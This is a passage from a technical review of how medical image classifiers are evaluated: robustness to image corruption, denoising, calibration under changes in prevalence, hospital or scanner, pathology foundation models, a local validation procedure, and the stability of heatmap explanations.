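| Reference | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 2.15 |

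BE is 1.60 / 2.15, or 0.74, so the classifier makes about a quarter fewer errors than the reference on corrupted images. Corruption raises the classifier's error by 1.60 − 5 × 0.20 = 0.60 and the reference's by 2.15 − 5 × 0.25 = 0.90. rBE is therefore 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, meaning the classifier's error rises by a third less. Both measures are needed, because a program that always gives the same diagnosis has an rBE of zero, since noise does not increase its error.

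Di Salvo and colleagues compared five networks that were already standard in 2024, using AlexNet, a 2012 design, as the reference. The table shows averages over the 12 datasets, with BE and rBE multiplied by 100.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
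| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

VGG16 was the best network on clean images, but its balanced accuracy fell by 14.6 points on corrupted images. ViT-B/16, a transformer, lost only 6.9 points and was clearly the best on those images. A team that chose a network by its accuracy on clean images would have picked the wrong one for a clinic with many poor-quality images.

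The table also shows a weakness of rBE. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet (14.6 against 15.8), yet its rBE of 114 suggests that it lost more. This can happen because rBE averages ratios, so a corruption that hardly affects the reference can dominate the result. Suppose the reference loses 2 points to one corruption and 30 to another, while the classifier loses 6 and 20. The classifier loses less in total, but its average ratio is (3 + 0.67) / 2, or 1.83. VGG16 did worse than AlexNet on compression and pixelation but better in every other category.

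A reference that performs poorly even on clean images causes a more serious distortion. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) used CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose model for matching images with text, as the reference. On one set of blood cell images, CLIP was only 17.8% accurate without corruption and 18.4% accurate with it. Its accuracy was already so low that corruption could barely reduce it. The error of RobustMedCLIP, their model adapted to medical images, rose from about 20% on clean images to about 57% on corrupted ones. Its score of 70 on corrupted images, with CLIP set to 100, nevertheless makes it look robust. Reports should therefore give the unadjusted accuracy at each severity alongside any normalised score.

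### Training on the test corruptions

Developers often add noisy images to the training data, which is a sensible way to make a classifier more robust. But if the test uses the same corruptions, it measures only how well the classifier handles faults it was trained on, and hospital images will also have faults that nobody simulated.

Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with and without corrupted images. Without them, its AUROC on the corrupted test images averaged 84.1 (out of 100). Training on all the test corruptions raised this by 9.2 points. When they left out the category being tested, for example by training without any noise and then testing on noise, the gain was 4.0 points. RandAugment, a general method that applies random changes such as altered contrast, gained 3.9 points. More than half of the 9.2-point gain therefore depended on having seen the same category of corruption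 in training.

Chuah and colleagues found that classifiers trained with some degraded images did better on degraded test images and about as well on clean ones. But in their tests of single perturbations, classifiers trained on blurred images were tested only on blurred images, so the results don't show whether they would do well on noisy ones. Imam and colleagues avoid this problem by telling users of their benchmark to train only on clean images. A less restrictive rule is to reserve at least one category of corruption for testing and list the categories used in training in the protocol.

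### Results for medical foundation models

Medical pretraining has not reliably made models more robust. Imam and colleagues found that MedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, made about a quarter fewer errors than CLIP on corrupted mammograms but more than twice as many on corrupted retinal photographs. Most of the retinal gap was already present on clean images.

Cui and colleagues tested models that outline organs and lesions or answer questions about images, so their results apply only indirectly to classifiers. The models' robustness depended heavily on how developers adapted them to their task. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the overlap between predicted and correct outlines fell by an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1 when images were corrupted. With retraining of the whole network, it fell by 0.025. Nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions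 were specific to medical imaging, so a benchmark of only general noise and blur would have missed them.

High accuracy on clean images did not make the general-purpose models robust to corruption either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the most questions correctly on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images were corrupted. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points. Newer models have since replaced both.

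Liu and colleagues tested 40 multimodal models, which take both images and text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points over the two severity levels, and most of the loss occurred at the higher level. Artefacts such as those from incomplete CT or MRI data lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, motion by 4.6, and changes in brightness and contrast by 2.0. Every model was overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew as the images got worse. Liu and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer in ten attempts, so these gaps are not directly comparable with a classifier's ECE.

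The models ranked in nearly the same order on images with simulated faults as on 2,000 images with real quality problems. This is good evidence that simulated faults can help people choose between models, though it doesn't show that accuracy would fall by the same amount in a clinic.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) found that no small network design was the most robust on every dataset. *CRS-Bench* (2026) compares medical networks on four properties, including robustness to noise and poor image quality.

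### Radiologists and classifiers on the same noisy images

A comparison with human readers shows whether a noisy image is still readable. In *DreamOn*, Lerch, Huber and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on 600 breast ultrasound images to distinguish normal tissue, benign lesions and cancer. They added noise to the 90 test images at six levels, doubling the intensity each time until most networks did no better than chance. Four radiologists classified 210 images, some without noise and the rest with Gaussian noise at the same six levels.

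Without noise, every network had a higher median balanced accuracy than the radiologists, but at the three highest noise levels every network had a lower one. The table shows median balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%.

| Noise level | Radiologists | Network trained on original images only | Network trained with DreamOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.7% | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 41.3% | 44.7% |
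| 6 | 58.4% | 34.7% | 45.3% |

DreamOn adds artificial training images that blend two diagnoses. It narrowed the gap between the classifier and radiologists on very noisy images, but it did worse than simpler methods on clean and mildly noisy ones. Before choosing DreamOn, a clinic would need to know how often its images are very noisy.

Every network's ECE rose with the noise, mostly because the networks became overconfident. The radiologists chose a diagnosis without giving probabilities, so the study can't compare their calibration with the networks'. Testers should calculate ECE at each severity, because an average over all severities could hide a sharp rise at the worst ones. Any recalibration fitted on clean images should stay unchanged.

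The study is small. The radiologists saw 30 images per noise level, and if these had the same mix of classes as the full dataset, only about five showed normal tissue. One more mistake on a normal image would then lower a radiologist's balanced accuracy by almost 7 points. Even so, the weakest radiologist beat every network in heavy noise, so the images still contained information that the networks did not use.

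### What denoising did for head CT

If noise is the problem, removing it before classification seems an obvious solution. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, tested this on CT scans of stroke patients. The classifier had to find the slices that contained damaged brain tissue, which were 242 of the 809 slices from ten test patients. After scaling each pixel value I to between 0 and 1, they replaced it with

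Poisson(λ × I) / λ,

where a smaller λ means more noise. They used fixed seeds for every slice.

The first experiment compared an existing classifier's results with and without a denoising network in front of it. The table shows average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 0.30.

| λ | Direct classification | Denoising first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most noise) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
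| 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 40 (least noise) | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Denoising may have improved the classifier's performance in the heaviest noise, though the 95% intervals overlap widely there. At the three mildest settings, it seriously harmed performance. At λ = 40, the denoised slices were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.99, yet the classifier did far worse on them. Measuring image quality is therefore no substitute for testing the classifier's diagnoses. At the three mildest settings, denoising also reduced the share of damaged slices in which the heatmap peaked inside the damage, from about a quarter to 1–2%.

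Average precision, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. At a threshold of 50%, direct classification found at most 12.8% of the damaged slices, and classification after denoising found none.

The existing networks' training images are unknown and may have included the test patients. Ghosal and colleagues therefore trained new networks on noisy slices, fixing the plan in advance and repeating each version five times. Direct classification had an average precision of 0.861. Training a denoiser and classifier together gave 0.840, a difference of −0.021 (95% interval −0.063 to 0.019). Extra training to preserve the edges of the damage raised the joint system's score to 0.856. None of the differences was statistically significant. With ten test patients, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from adding a denoiser, but the results don't justify the extra computing time.

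Ghosal and colleagues stress that their study does not show how a classifier would perform on real low-dose CT, because they added the noise to finished slices. The noise was probably also far too strong. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, with brain tissue at about 35. If the densest bone in a slice is at about 1,750, brain tissue has a scaled value of 0.02, and even at λ = 40 the noise there has a standard deviation of about 39 units. An early stroke changes the density by only a few units.

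The new direct classifier nevertheless did almost equally well at λ = 1 and λ = 40 (0.861 and 0.858). A classifier that detects faint changes in density should improve when there is less noise. This one may have relied on coarser features, such as a slice's height in the head, because damage is more common at some heights. Similar scores across noise levels can therefore be a reason to check which features a classifier uses.

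### Average, probabilistic and worst-case robustness

The results so far are averages over many images, with one or a few versions of the noise for each. They don't show how reliable the prediction is for an individual patient. Probabilistic robustness does, because it is the chance that the classifier still gives the right diagnosis for an image x after a random change δ:

R(x) = probability that the prediction for x + δ is correct,

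with δ drawn from a stated distribution up to a maximum size. Worst-case robustness asks whether any change of that size could cause an error. If 10 of 1,000 random versions of an image lead to a wrong diagnosis, its probabilistic robustness is about 99%, but it fails the worst-case test.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (July 2026), Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao argue that probabilistic robustness is more relevant to medicine than worst-case robustness, because scanner noise isn't selected to cause the most harm. They tested two networks on slides of bowel tissue. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% for changes in colour saturation, 66.0% for defocus and 40.2% for motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images and did better on defocus (72.3%), but about the same on motion blur (40.7%).

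Averaging R(x) over a whole test set loses much of the advantage of this measure, because the average is just the expected accuracy under random changes. Suppose two classifiers both average 90%, but one is right on 90% of the randomly changed versions of every image, while the other is always right on 90% of the images and always wrong on the rest, so taking another scan would never correct its errors. Reporting the share of images with a robustness above, say, 99% would distinguish them. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate for an image is below 1% takes about 300 versions of it without an error.

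Worst-case tests make sense when someone might manipulate images deliberately, or when a developer wants a guarantee. Most guarantees cover only the predicted diagnosis. *CalCErt* (October 2026), by Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, instead bounds the calibration error. For each bin of confidence, the gap between accuracy and average confidence after an attack should be at most

gap on clean images + allowance for sampling error + L × R,

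where R is the maximum size of the change to the image and L is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for any image in the bin. Take a bin of 200 images with a clean gap of 0.05, L = 1 and R = 0.1. The sampling allowance is 0.096 at a 95% confidence level, so the bound is about 0.25.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 public medical datasets. On the eight where the validation and test data were similar, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the bins for vision transformers, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. But the bounds were loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual gap. Knowing that a stated confidence of 90% is off by at most 40 points is of little use to a doctor. The bound is also not guaranteed to hold, because the method estimates L from the slope at each original image, and confidence may change faster nearby.

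The bound was much less dependable on the three datasets whose test images differed from the validation images. With a ResNet-18, it held in at least 95% of the bins on the eight matched datasets but in only 23% to 57% on these three, depending on the attack.

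## Testing at another hospital or on another scanner

A corruption test keeps the patients, the disease rate and the labels fixed, but all three can change at a new hospital. The images also change in ways that added noise doesn't reproduce. A laboratory's staining recipe or a manufacturer's image processing alters every image in a similar way, and a classifier can learn to recognise the resulting appearance. Most studies of calibration under distribution shift use artificially corrupted photographs, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that their findings may not hold for real shifts.

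### What changes between hospitals

| Change | Example | Measures it tends to disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Another scanner, dose or stain | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration; AUROC too if the image loses evidence |
| Patient mix | More early or mild disease | AUROC and sensitivity |
| Disease prevalence | From a specialist clinic to screening | Calibration and the share of flagged patients who are ill; AUROC stays the same |
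| Labelling practice | Counting a "possible" finding as present | Any measure, even if the classifier's outputs are the same |

If a new scanner raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking of patients and the AUROC hardly change, but more patients score above the threshold. The mix of patients also affects how well the scores rank them, because small tumours are harder to tell from healthy tissue than large ones.

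Labelling errors lower measured AUROC as well as measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a true AUROC of 0.93 for detecting a collapsed lung, but 10% of the images labelled "collapsed" are randomly chosen healthy ones. The measured AUROC is then about 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.89.

Prevalence is the easiest of the four to reason about. In diagnosis, the disease causes the appearance of the image, so the proportion of ill patients can change without changing how their images look. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) uses this to explain why discrimination stays constant and calibration doesn't. For many predictions of future outcomes, a change in the patients' characteristics instead alters discrimination and leaves calibration intact.

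### How prevalence alone breaks calibration

A hypothetical classifier gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%. At both hospitals, it gives a risk of 80% to four in five ill patients and one in five healthy patients.

| | Development hospital | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: ill / healthy | 500 / 500 | 100 / 900 |
| Stated risk 80%: ill / healthy | 400 / 100 | 80 / 180 |
| Real risk in that group | 80% | 31% |
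| Stated risk 20%: ill / healthy | 100 / 400 | 20 / 720 |
| Real risk in that group | 20% | 2.7% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE of the risk of disease | 0 | 0.256 |

Accuracy at a threshold of 50% is also 80% in both places, so neither of the usual measures gives any warning.

If only the prevalence has changed, the correction is exact:

new odds = stated odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

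When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, its odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds of each stated risk should also be divided by 9. A stated risk of 80% has odds of 4, which become 4/9, or a risk of 31%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it moves all stated risks towards 50% or all of them away from it, so a stated risk of 80% would always stay above 50%.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 public medical image tasks. They resampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the shift, and temperature scaling was not enough to correct it. Their method combines temperature scaling with an offset for each class. It fits both on the development data, weighting each class by its new prevalence divided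 by its old one. This kept calibration error close to zero, even when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong, and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. The method needs no labelled images from the new hospital. Resampling changes only prevalence, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the scanner changes too.

### From CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (November 2026), Zhang, Lam and colleagues studied what happens when everything changes together. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, to estimate the probability of a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They then tested the unchanged networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, using 1,816 images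 for pneumothorax and 1,702 for effusion.

| Finding | Network | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | ResNet-50 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 7.8 |
| Pneumothorax | DenseNet-121 | 0.935 | 0.810 | 12.5 |
| Effusion | ResNet-50 | 0.932 | 0.855 | 7.7 |
| Effusion | DenseNet-121 | 0.926 | 0.853 | 7.3 |

DenseNet-121 was better at detecting pneumothorax on CheXpert but worse on MIMIC-CXR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a hospital shouldn't choose a classifier by its results on the development data.

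That advice is sensible, but this reversal is weak evidence for it. The CheXpert results come from only 202 images, about seven of which (3.5%) showed a pneumothorax. Pairing each of those seven with each of the other 195 gives 1,365 pairs, so DenseNet-121's lead of 0.021 amounts to about 29 pairs. It would have lost that lead if it had ranked just one pneumothorax image below 29 more of the images without one. On MIMIC-CXR, the 95% intervals also overlap widely (0.795 to 0.875 for ResNet-50 and 0.763 to 0.852 for DenseNet-121).

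The losses are probably somewhat exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues used the same 202 images to choose the best version of each network, which inflates the CheXpert scores. The labels also differ, because radiologists labelled CheXpert's validation images while software extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from written reports. The team counted uncertain findings as present in training but left them out of the MIMIC-CXR test.

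They also used the 202 images to fit a temperature for each network and finding, then applied it to MIMIC-CXR. The table shows the MIMIC-CXR results before and after scaling. The last column is the average confidence in the wrong predictions.

| Finding, network | Temperature | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ResNet-50 | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.049 → 0.050 | 83.3% → 86.4% |
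| Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.057 → 0.057 | 79.1% → 81.9% |
| Effusion, ResNet-50 | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.182 → 0.187 | 72.1% → 76.4% |
| Effusion, DenseNet-121 | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.159 → 0.162 | 70.2% → 74.1% |

The correction barely changed ECE but raised the confidence in wrong predictions in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues want studies to report this confidence alongside ECE, because a confident mistake is more likely to mislead a doctor.

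However, the rise in all four settings follows from the temperatures and would have occurred at any hospital, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. A classifier can also score well on this measure by always staying near 50%, since it is then never confidently wrong. The Brier score is a fairer test, and it got slightly worse or stayed the same.

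The temperatures were also unreliable from the start, because seven pneumothorax cases are too few to fit a temperature well and reusing the model selection images tends to leave confidence too high. A larger recalibration set might have given a different result.

The Brier scores are more worrying. About 5.9% of the MIMIC-CXR images showed a pneumothorax, so a program that gave every patient a risk of 5.9% would score about 0.056. DenseNet-121 scored 0.057, which means its probabilities were no more accurate than the base rate, even though its AUROC was 0.81.

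To explain the reversal, Zhang and colleagues looked at heatmaps of confident predictions. In 15 of 18 correct pneumothorax detections, DenseNet-121's heatmap centred on the upper right lung, and the heatmaps for its eight confident false alarms looked the same. ResNet-50's heatmaps were more varied, and it had four confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 had learned where a pneumothorax usually appears in CheXpert, where many cases may follow the insertion of a catheter on the right side. This explanation rests on judging a few dozen images by eye, and it is doubtful because the team randomly flipped the training images left to right, so the networks saw each pneumothorax about equally often on either side.

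### Whether a correction survives the move

Larger comparisons also suggest that good calibration on the development data is a poor guide to calibration on outside data. *MVC-Bench* ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on the development data and again on outside datasets. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and none of the correlations was significantly positive. With only seven methods, each correlation is imprecise, but an average this close to zero means that the ranking on the development data had almost no predictive value.

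Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, using images that included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For single networks, the most reliable way to improve calibration under shift was to add photographs of unrelated textures to the recalibration set, about one for every ten medical images. This often worsened calibration on data like the training data. It also didn't help when they averaged several networks, where recalibrating each network before averaging worked better. Networks that started from a foundation model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, regardless of the correction used.

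A hospital with no local labels could use these findings to choose a safer default. It would still have to test that default on its own scanner, because an average over eight tasks doesn't guarantee a good result there.

### Simulating a change in the patient

Few hospitals have enough test patients of every age, sex and scanner to compare them all. Counterfactual marginalisation instead asks how a prediction would change if the same patient had, for example, been older. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, proposed it in September 2026 for variables that should not affect the diagnosis, known as nuisance variables. It works as follows:

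1. Choose the nuisance variables and how much weight each value gets. Ibrahim and colleagues used two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, all weighted equally.
2. For each test image, use a generative model to infer the features particular to that patient. Keep these fixed, change the age or sex, and generate a new image. This gives 16 versions per patient.
3. Run the unchanged classifier on every version and average the probabilities. The average is the marginalised prediction.
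4. Compare the marginalised predictions with the true diagnoses, using log loss for the overall risk of error and the Brier score and ECE for calibration.
5. Measure stability from the variance of the predictions across versions and from the flip rate, which is the share of versions whose label differs from that of the original image. This step needs no diagnoses.

Suppose a classifier gives four versions of one X-ray disease probabilities of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and gave the original image 40%. The marginalised prediction is the average, 50%, and the variance is 0.025. At a threshold of 50%, two of the four versions change the label, so the flip rate is 50%. If the patient is ill, the marginalised prediction has a squared error of 0.25, while the four separate predictions have an average squared error of 0.275. The difference equals the variance, so averaging hides the instability unless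 the tester also reports it.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked the method on classifiers for pleural effusion they had deliberately biased. In one, they added 1 to the predicted log-odds of disease for all women. This can't change the AUROC among women or among men. The log loss on the original images hardly moved (0.444 to 0.443), but the log loss of the marginalised predictions rose from 0.501 to 0.629. When they increased the bias in nine steps, the ordinary log loss rose in an average of 6.3 steps and the marginalised log loss in 8.3.

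The method depends heavily on the generator, which must produce realistic images and change only what age would alter, without adding or removing the disease. The unbiased classifier's results suggest that these conditions did not fully hold. On CheXpert, marginalisation worsened its Brier score from 0.143 to 0.202 and its ECE from 0.030 to 0.083. The supposedly unbiased classifier may instead have relied on age and sex, and the scores can't separate the two explanations. A tester can estimate the generator's effect by regenerating each image with the patient's real age and sex, since any change in the prediction then comes from the generator.

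Ibrahim and colleagues varied only age and sex. The same steps could in principle apply to scanners, but the generator would need training images from each one, so it couldn't simulate a scanner that wasn't in its training data. They recommend the method as an addition to external validation rather than a replacement.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Some of the clearest evidence that a change of laboratory can affect a classifier's results comes from pathology. Pathology foundation models convert small patches of a slide into lists of numbers, called features, which developers use to train a simple classifier. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these models on slides from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work,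 the hospital of origin could be predicted from the features with 88–98% accuracy. One classifier labelled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on diagnosis. They trained classifiers to distinguish 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour and similar lesions, using slides stained and scanned at one London hospital. They then tested the classifiers on 280 other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained in many hospitals but scanned on the same type of machine. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

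| Model | One hospital | Many hospitals | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 (not a foundation model) | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

CONCH-v1.5 and Path Foundation were within three points of the best model on slides from the home hospital but more than 13 points behind on the other slides. Adding just 121 slides from other hospitals to the training data significantly improved both, as well as UNI-v2 and ResNet50. The gains for TITAN, Virchow and PRISM were not significant.

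The two test sets contained different patients, and slides that other hospitals send to a specialist centre could well be harder cases, so staining may not explain the whole loss. Chai and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner better by scanning the same slides on three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each set of scans and tested all three on scans from one machine. TITAN and UNI-v2 did well whichever scanner supplied the training images. CONCH-v1.5, PRISM, ResNet50 and Virchow lost accuracy when the scanners differed, although Virchow had done well with new stains.

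A hospital signature does the most harm when it coincides with the diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) drew training slides from two hospitals and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, until each hospital supplied only one diagnosis. The test slides had no such link. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, substantially in most cases. They also tried ComBat, a statistical method that removes average differences between hospitals from the features. ComBat lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations, perhaps because it also removed useful diagnostic information.

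Further training looks more promising. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised every model's score on an index of robustness to differences between medical centres by 0.048 to 0.366, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Testers can also look for the problem before training any classifier. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculate for each patch

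margin = (d_hospital − d_diagnosis) / (d_hospital + d_diagnosis).

Here d_diagnosis is a patch's average distance to the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and d_hospital is its average distance to the five most similar patches with another diagnosis from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to the same-hospital patches than to the same-diagnosis ones. On one set of breast cancer slides, the share of patches with a margin of zero or below ranged from 9% to 99% across 20 models. Models with higher typical margins lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training data (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets). The correlations were weaker for hospitals absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85, so the margin can help shortlist models but can't replace a local test.

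### A procedure for local validation

A hospital that is considering a classifier can run the test in this order:

1. Freeze the classifier, its image processing and its threshold. Collect consecutive patients from the intended use, so that the sample has the local prevalence. With a disease rate of 6%, 100 cases take about 1,700 patients.
2. Check that none of the images appear in the development data. Have local experts label them, and find out how the developers treated uncertain findings.
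3. Measure AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, net benefit and the calibration plot, with intervals that count patients rather than images.
4. Compare the calibration intercept with the value that the change in prevalence predicts, which is the logarithm of the new prevalence odds divided by the old. In the screening example, this is ln(1/9), or −2.2. If the measured intercept is close to it, the slope is near 1 and AUROC has held up, prevalence probably explains the miscalibration. A large difference points to the scanner, the patients or the labels.
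5. Recalibrate on one part of the local patients and test on the rest. With few cases, adjust only the intercept. Fit the slope as well if there are enough cases, and use more flexible methods only with much more data. Keep the threshold that reflects the harms, and apply it to the corrected risks.
6. Repeat the calibration check for each scanner, for bedside and department images, and by sex and age. If patients with a stated risk of 20% have a real risk of 10% on one scanner and 30% on another, and the groups are equally large, the overall plot will look perfect. Report the number of cases in each group, and treat a group with only a handful as untested.
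7. If AUROC is too low, recalibrating won't rescue the classifier. The options are to retrain with local images, as Chai and colleagues did with 121 slides, or to reject the classifier. A retrained classifier, or one that adjusts itself to incoming images (test-time adaptation), needs a new test on patients it hasn't seen.
8. Repeat the test after a change of scanner, software, staining or referral pattern. Between tests, track the share of patients the classifier flags, which needs no labels and can reveal a sudden shift.

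## Testing whether explanations stay stable

A hospital that shows heatmaps to its doctors also needs to test the heatmaps, and looking through examples is not enough. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain DenseNet-121's false alarms from a few dozen heatmaps, and their explanation remains doubtful. In a stability test, the tester changes an image in a way that should not matter, produces a new heatmap and measures how much it differs from the first. The result depends on both the network and the attribution method used to produce the heatmaps.

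### How the common methods produce a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of that name. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each one records where in the image a particular pattern occurs. In a ResNet-50 with input images 224 pixels wide, a feature map has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. If A_k(i, j) is the value in cell (i, j) of feature map k, and y is the score for the diagnosis, Grad-CAM calculates

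w_k = average over all cells of ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of w_k × A_k(i, j)).

The slope ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j) is the rate at which the score y changes as the value in cell (i, j) of feature map A_k increases. Each feature map gets a single weight, and software combines the weighted maps into one grid and stretches it to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM averages over the whole grid, so a pattern that fills one cell can get much less weight than one that fills ten. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average instead, with cell weights calculated from higher derivatives of the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes this as an advantage for tissue slides, which can contain many separate areas of tumour.

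LayerCAM multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own slope instead of an average slope. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each with a value of 4, and their slopes are 0.6 and −0.2. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 0.2 and gives both cells a score of 0.8. LayerCAM gives the first cell 2.4 and the second 0, because it sets negative results to zero.

Integrated Gradients works on the pixels themselves. It compares the image x with a baseline b, often a black image, and follows a straight path from one to the other. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give its formula, which for pixel i amounts to

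score of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F / ∂x_i along the path,

where F is the network's output for the diagnosis. The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(b). If the network gives an X-ray a probability of 90% and the black image 10%, they add up to 0.8. The choice of baseline matters, because a black pixel compared with a black baseline always scores zero. The escaped air around a collapsed lung looks nearly black on an X-ray, so a black baseline can hide part of the evidence.

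A heatmap can change while the prediction stays the same because all four methods depend on slopes. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. A neural network can have similar ripples, so a little noise in the image can change the slope much more than the prediction. Integrated Gradients averages many slopes, which reduces this effect.

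Related methods can also give different explanations of an unchanged image. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) applied five methods from the Grad-CAM family to one network and one X-ray of an enlarged heart, and the heatmaps differed substantially in position and size.

### The test step by step

1. Choose a change that should not affect the diagnosis, and fix its size in advance. Common choices are faint noise, slight blur, a small rotation and a change in brightness. For tissue slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends varying the stain. An expert should confirm on a sample of images that the finding is still visible.
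2. Run the classifier on the original and changed images, and keep the cases whose predicted diagnosis stays the same. Produce both heatmaps for that diagnosis.
3. Undo any geometric change. After rotating an image by 10 degrees, rotate its heatmap back and compare only the area that both images contain. Otherwise a hot spot 8 cm from the centre would appear to have moved 1.4 cm, even if it had followed the lesion perfectly.
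4. Normalise both heatmaps in the same way, for example by scaling each to run from 0 to 1. Record any smoothing or other processing.
5. Compare the heatmaps using at least two measures, and repeat random changes with several seeds.
6. Report the spread of the results as well as the mean, separately for each diagnosis.

Testers can separate an unstable heatmap from an unstable classifier by comparing heatmaps only for images whose prediction stays the same after noise is added, but this also removes many of the hardest images. If noise changes 5% of one classifier's predictions and 30% of another's, the second could still get the better heatmap score because the test has dropped the images on which it was least stable. Testers should report the share of images they dropped, and compare two classifiers only on images where neither prediction changed.

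Scaling a heatmap from 0 to 1 makes every value depend on the highest one. If noise creates a single cell with twice the old maximum, the scaled values of all the other cells halve. A cell at 0.3 then drops to 0.15, below a cut-off of 0.2, although its unscaled value hasn't changed. Keeping a fixed share of cells, such as the hottest 20%, avoids this problem.

The tester also needs a baseline for judging similarity scores, because chest X-ray heatmaps often centre on the same area whoever the patient is. If heatmaps from different patients with the same diagnosis have an average similarity of 0.70, a score of 0.75 for the same patient with and without noise is poor. Methods that use random sampling, such as SHAP, can also give different heatmaps for an identical image, so the tester should run them twice on unchanged images to measure how much of the variation comes from the method.

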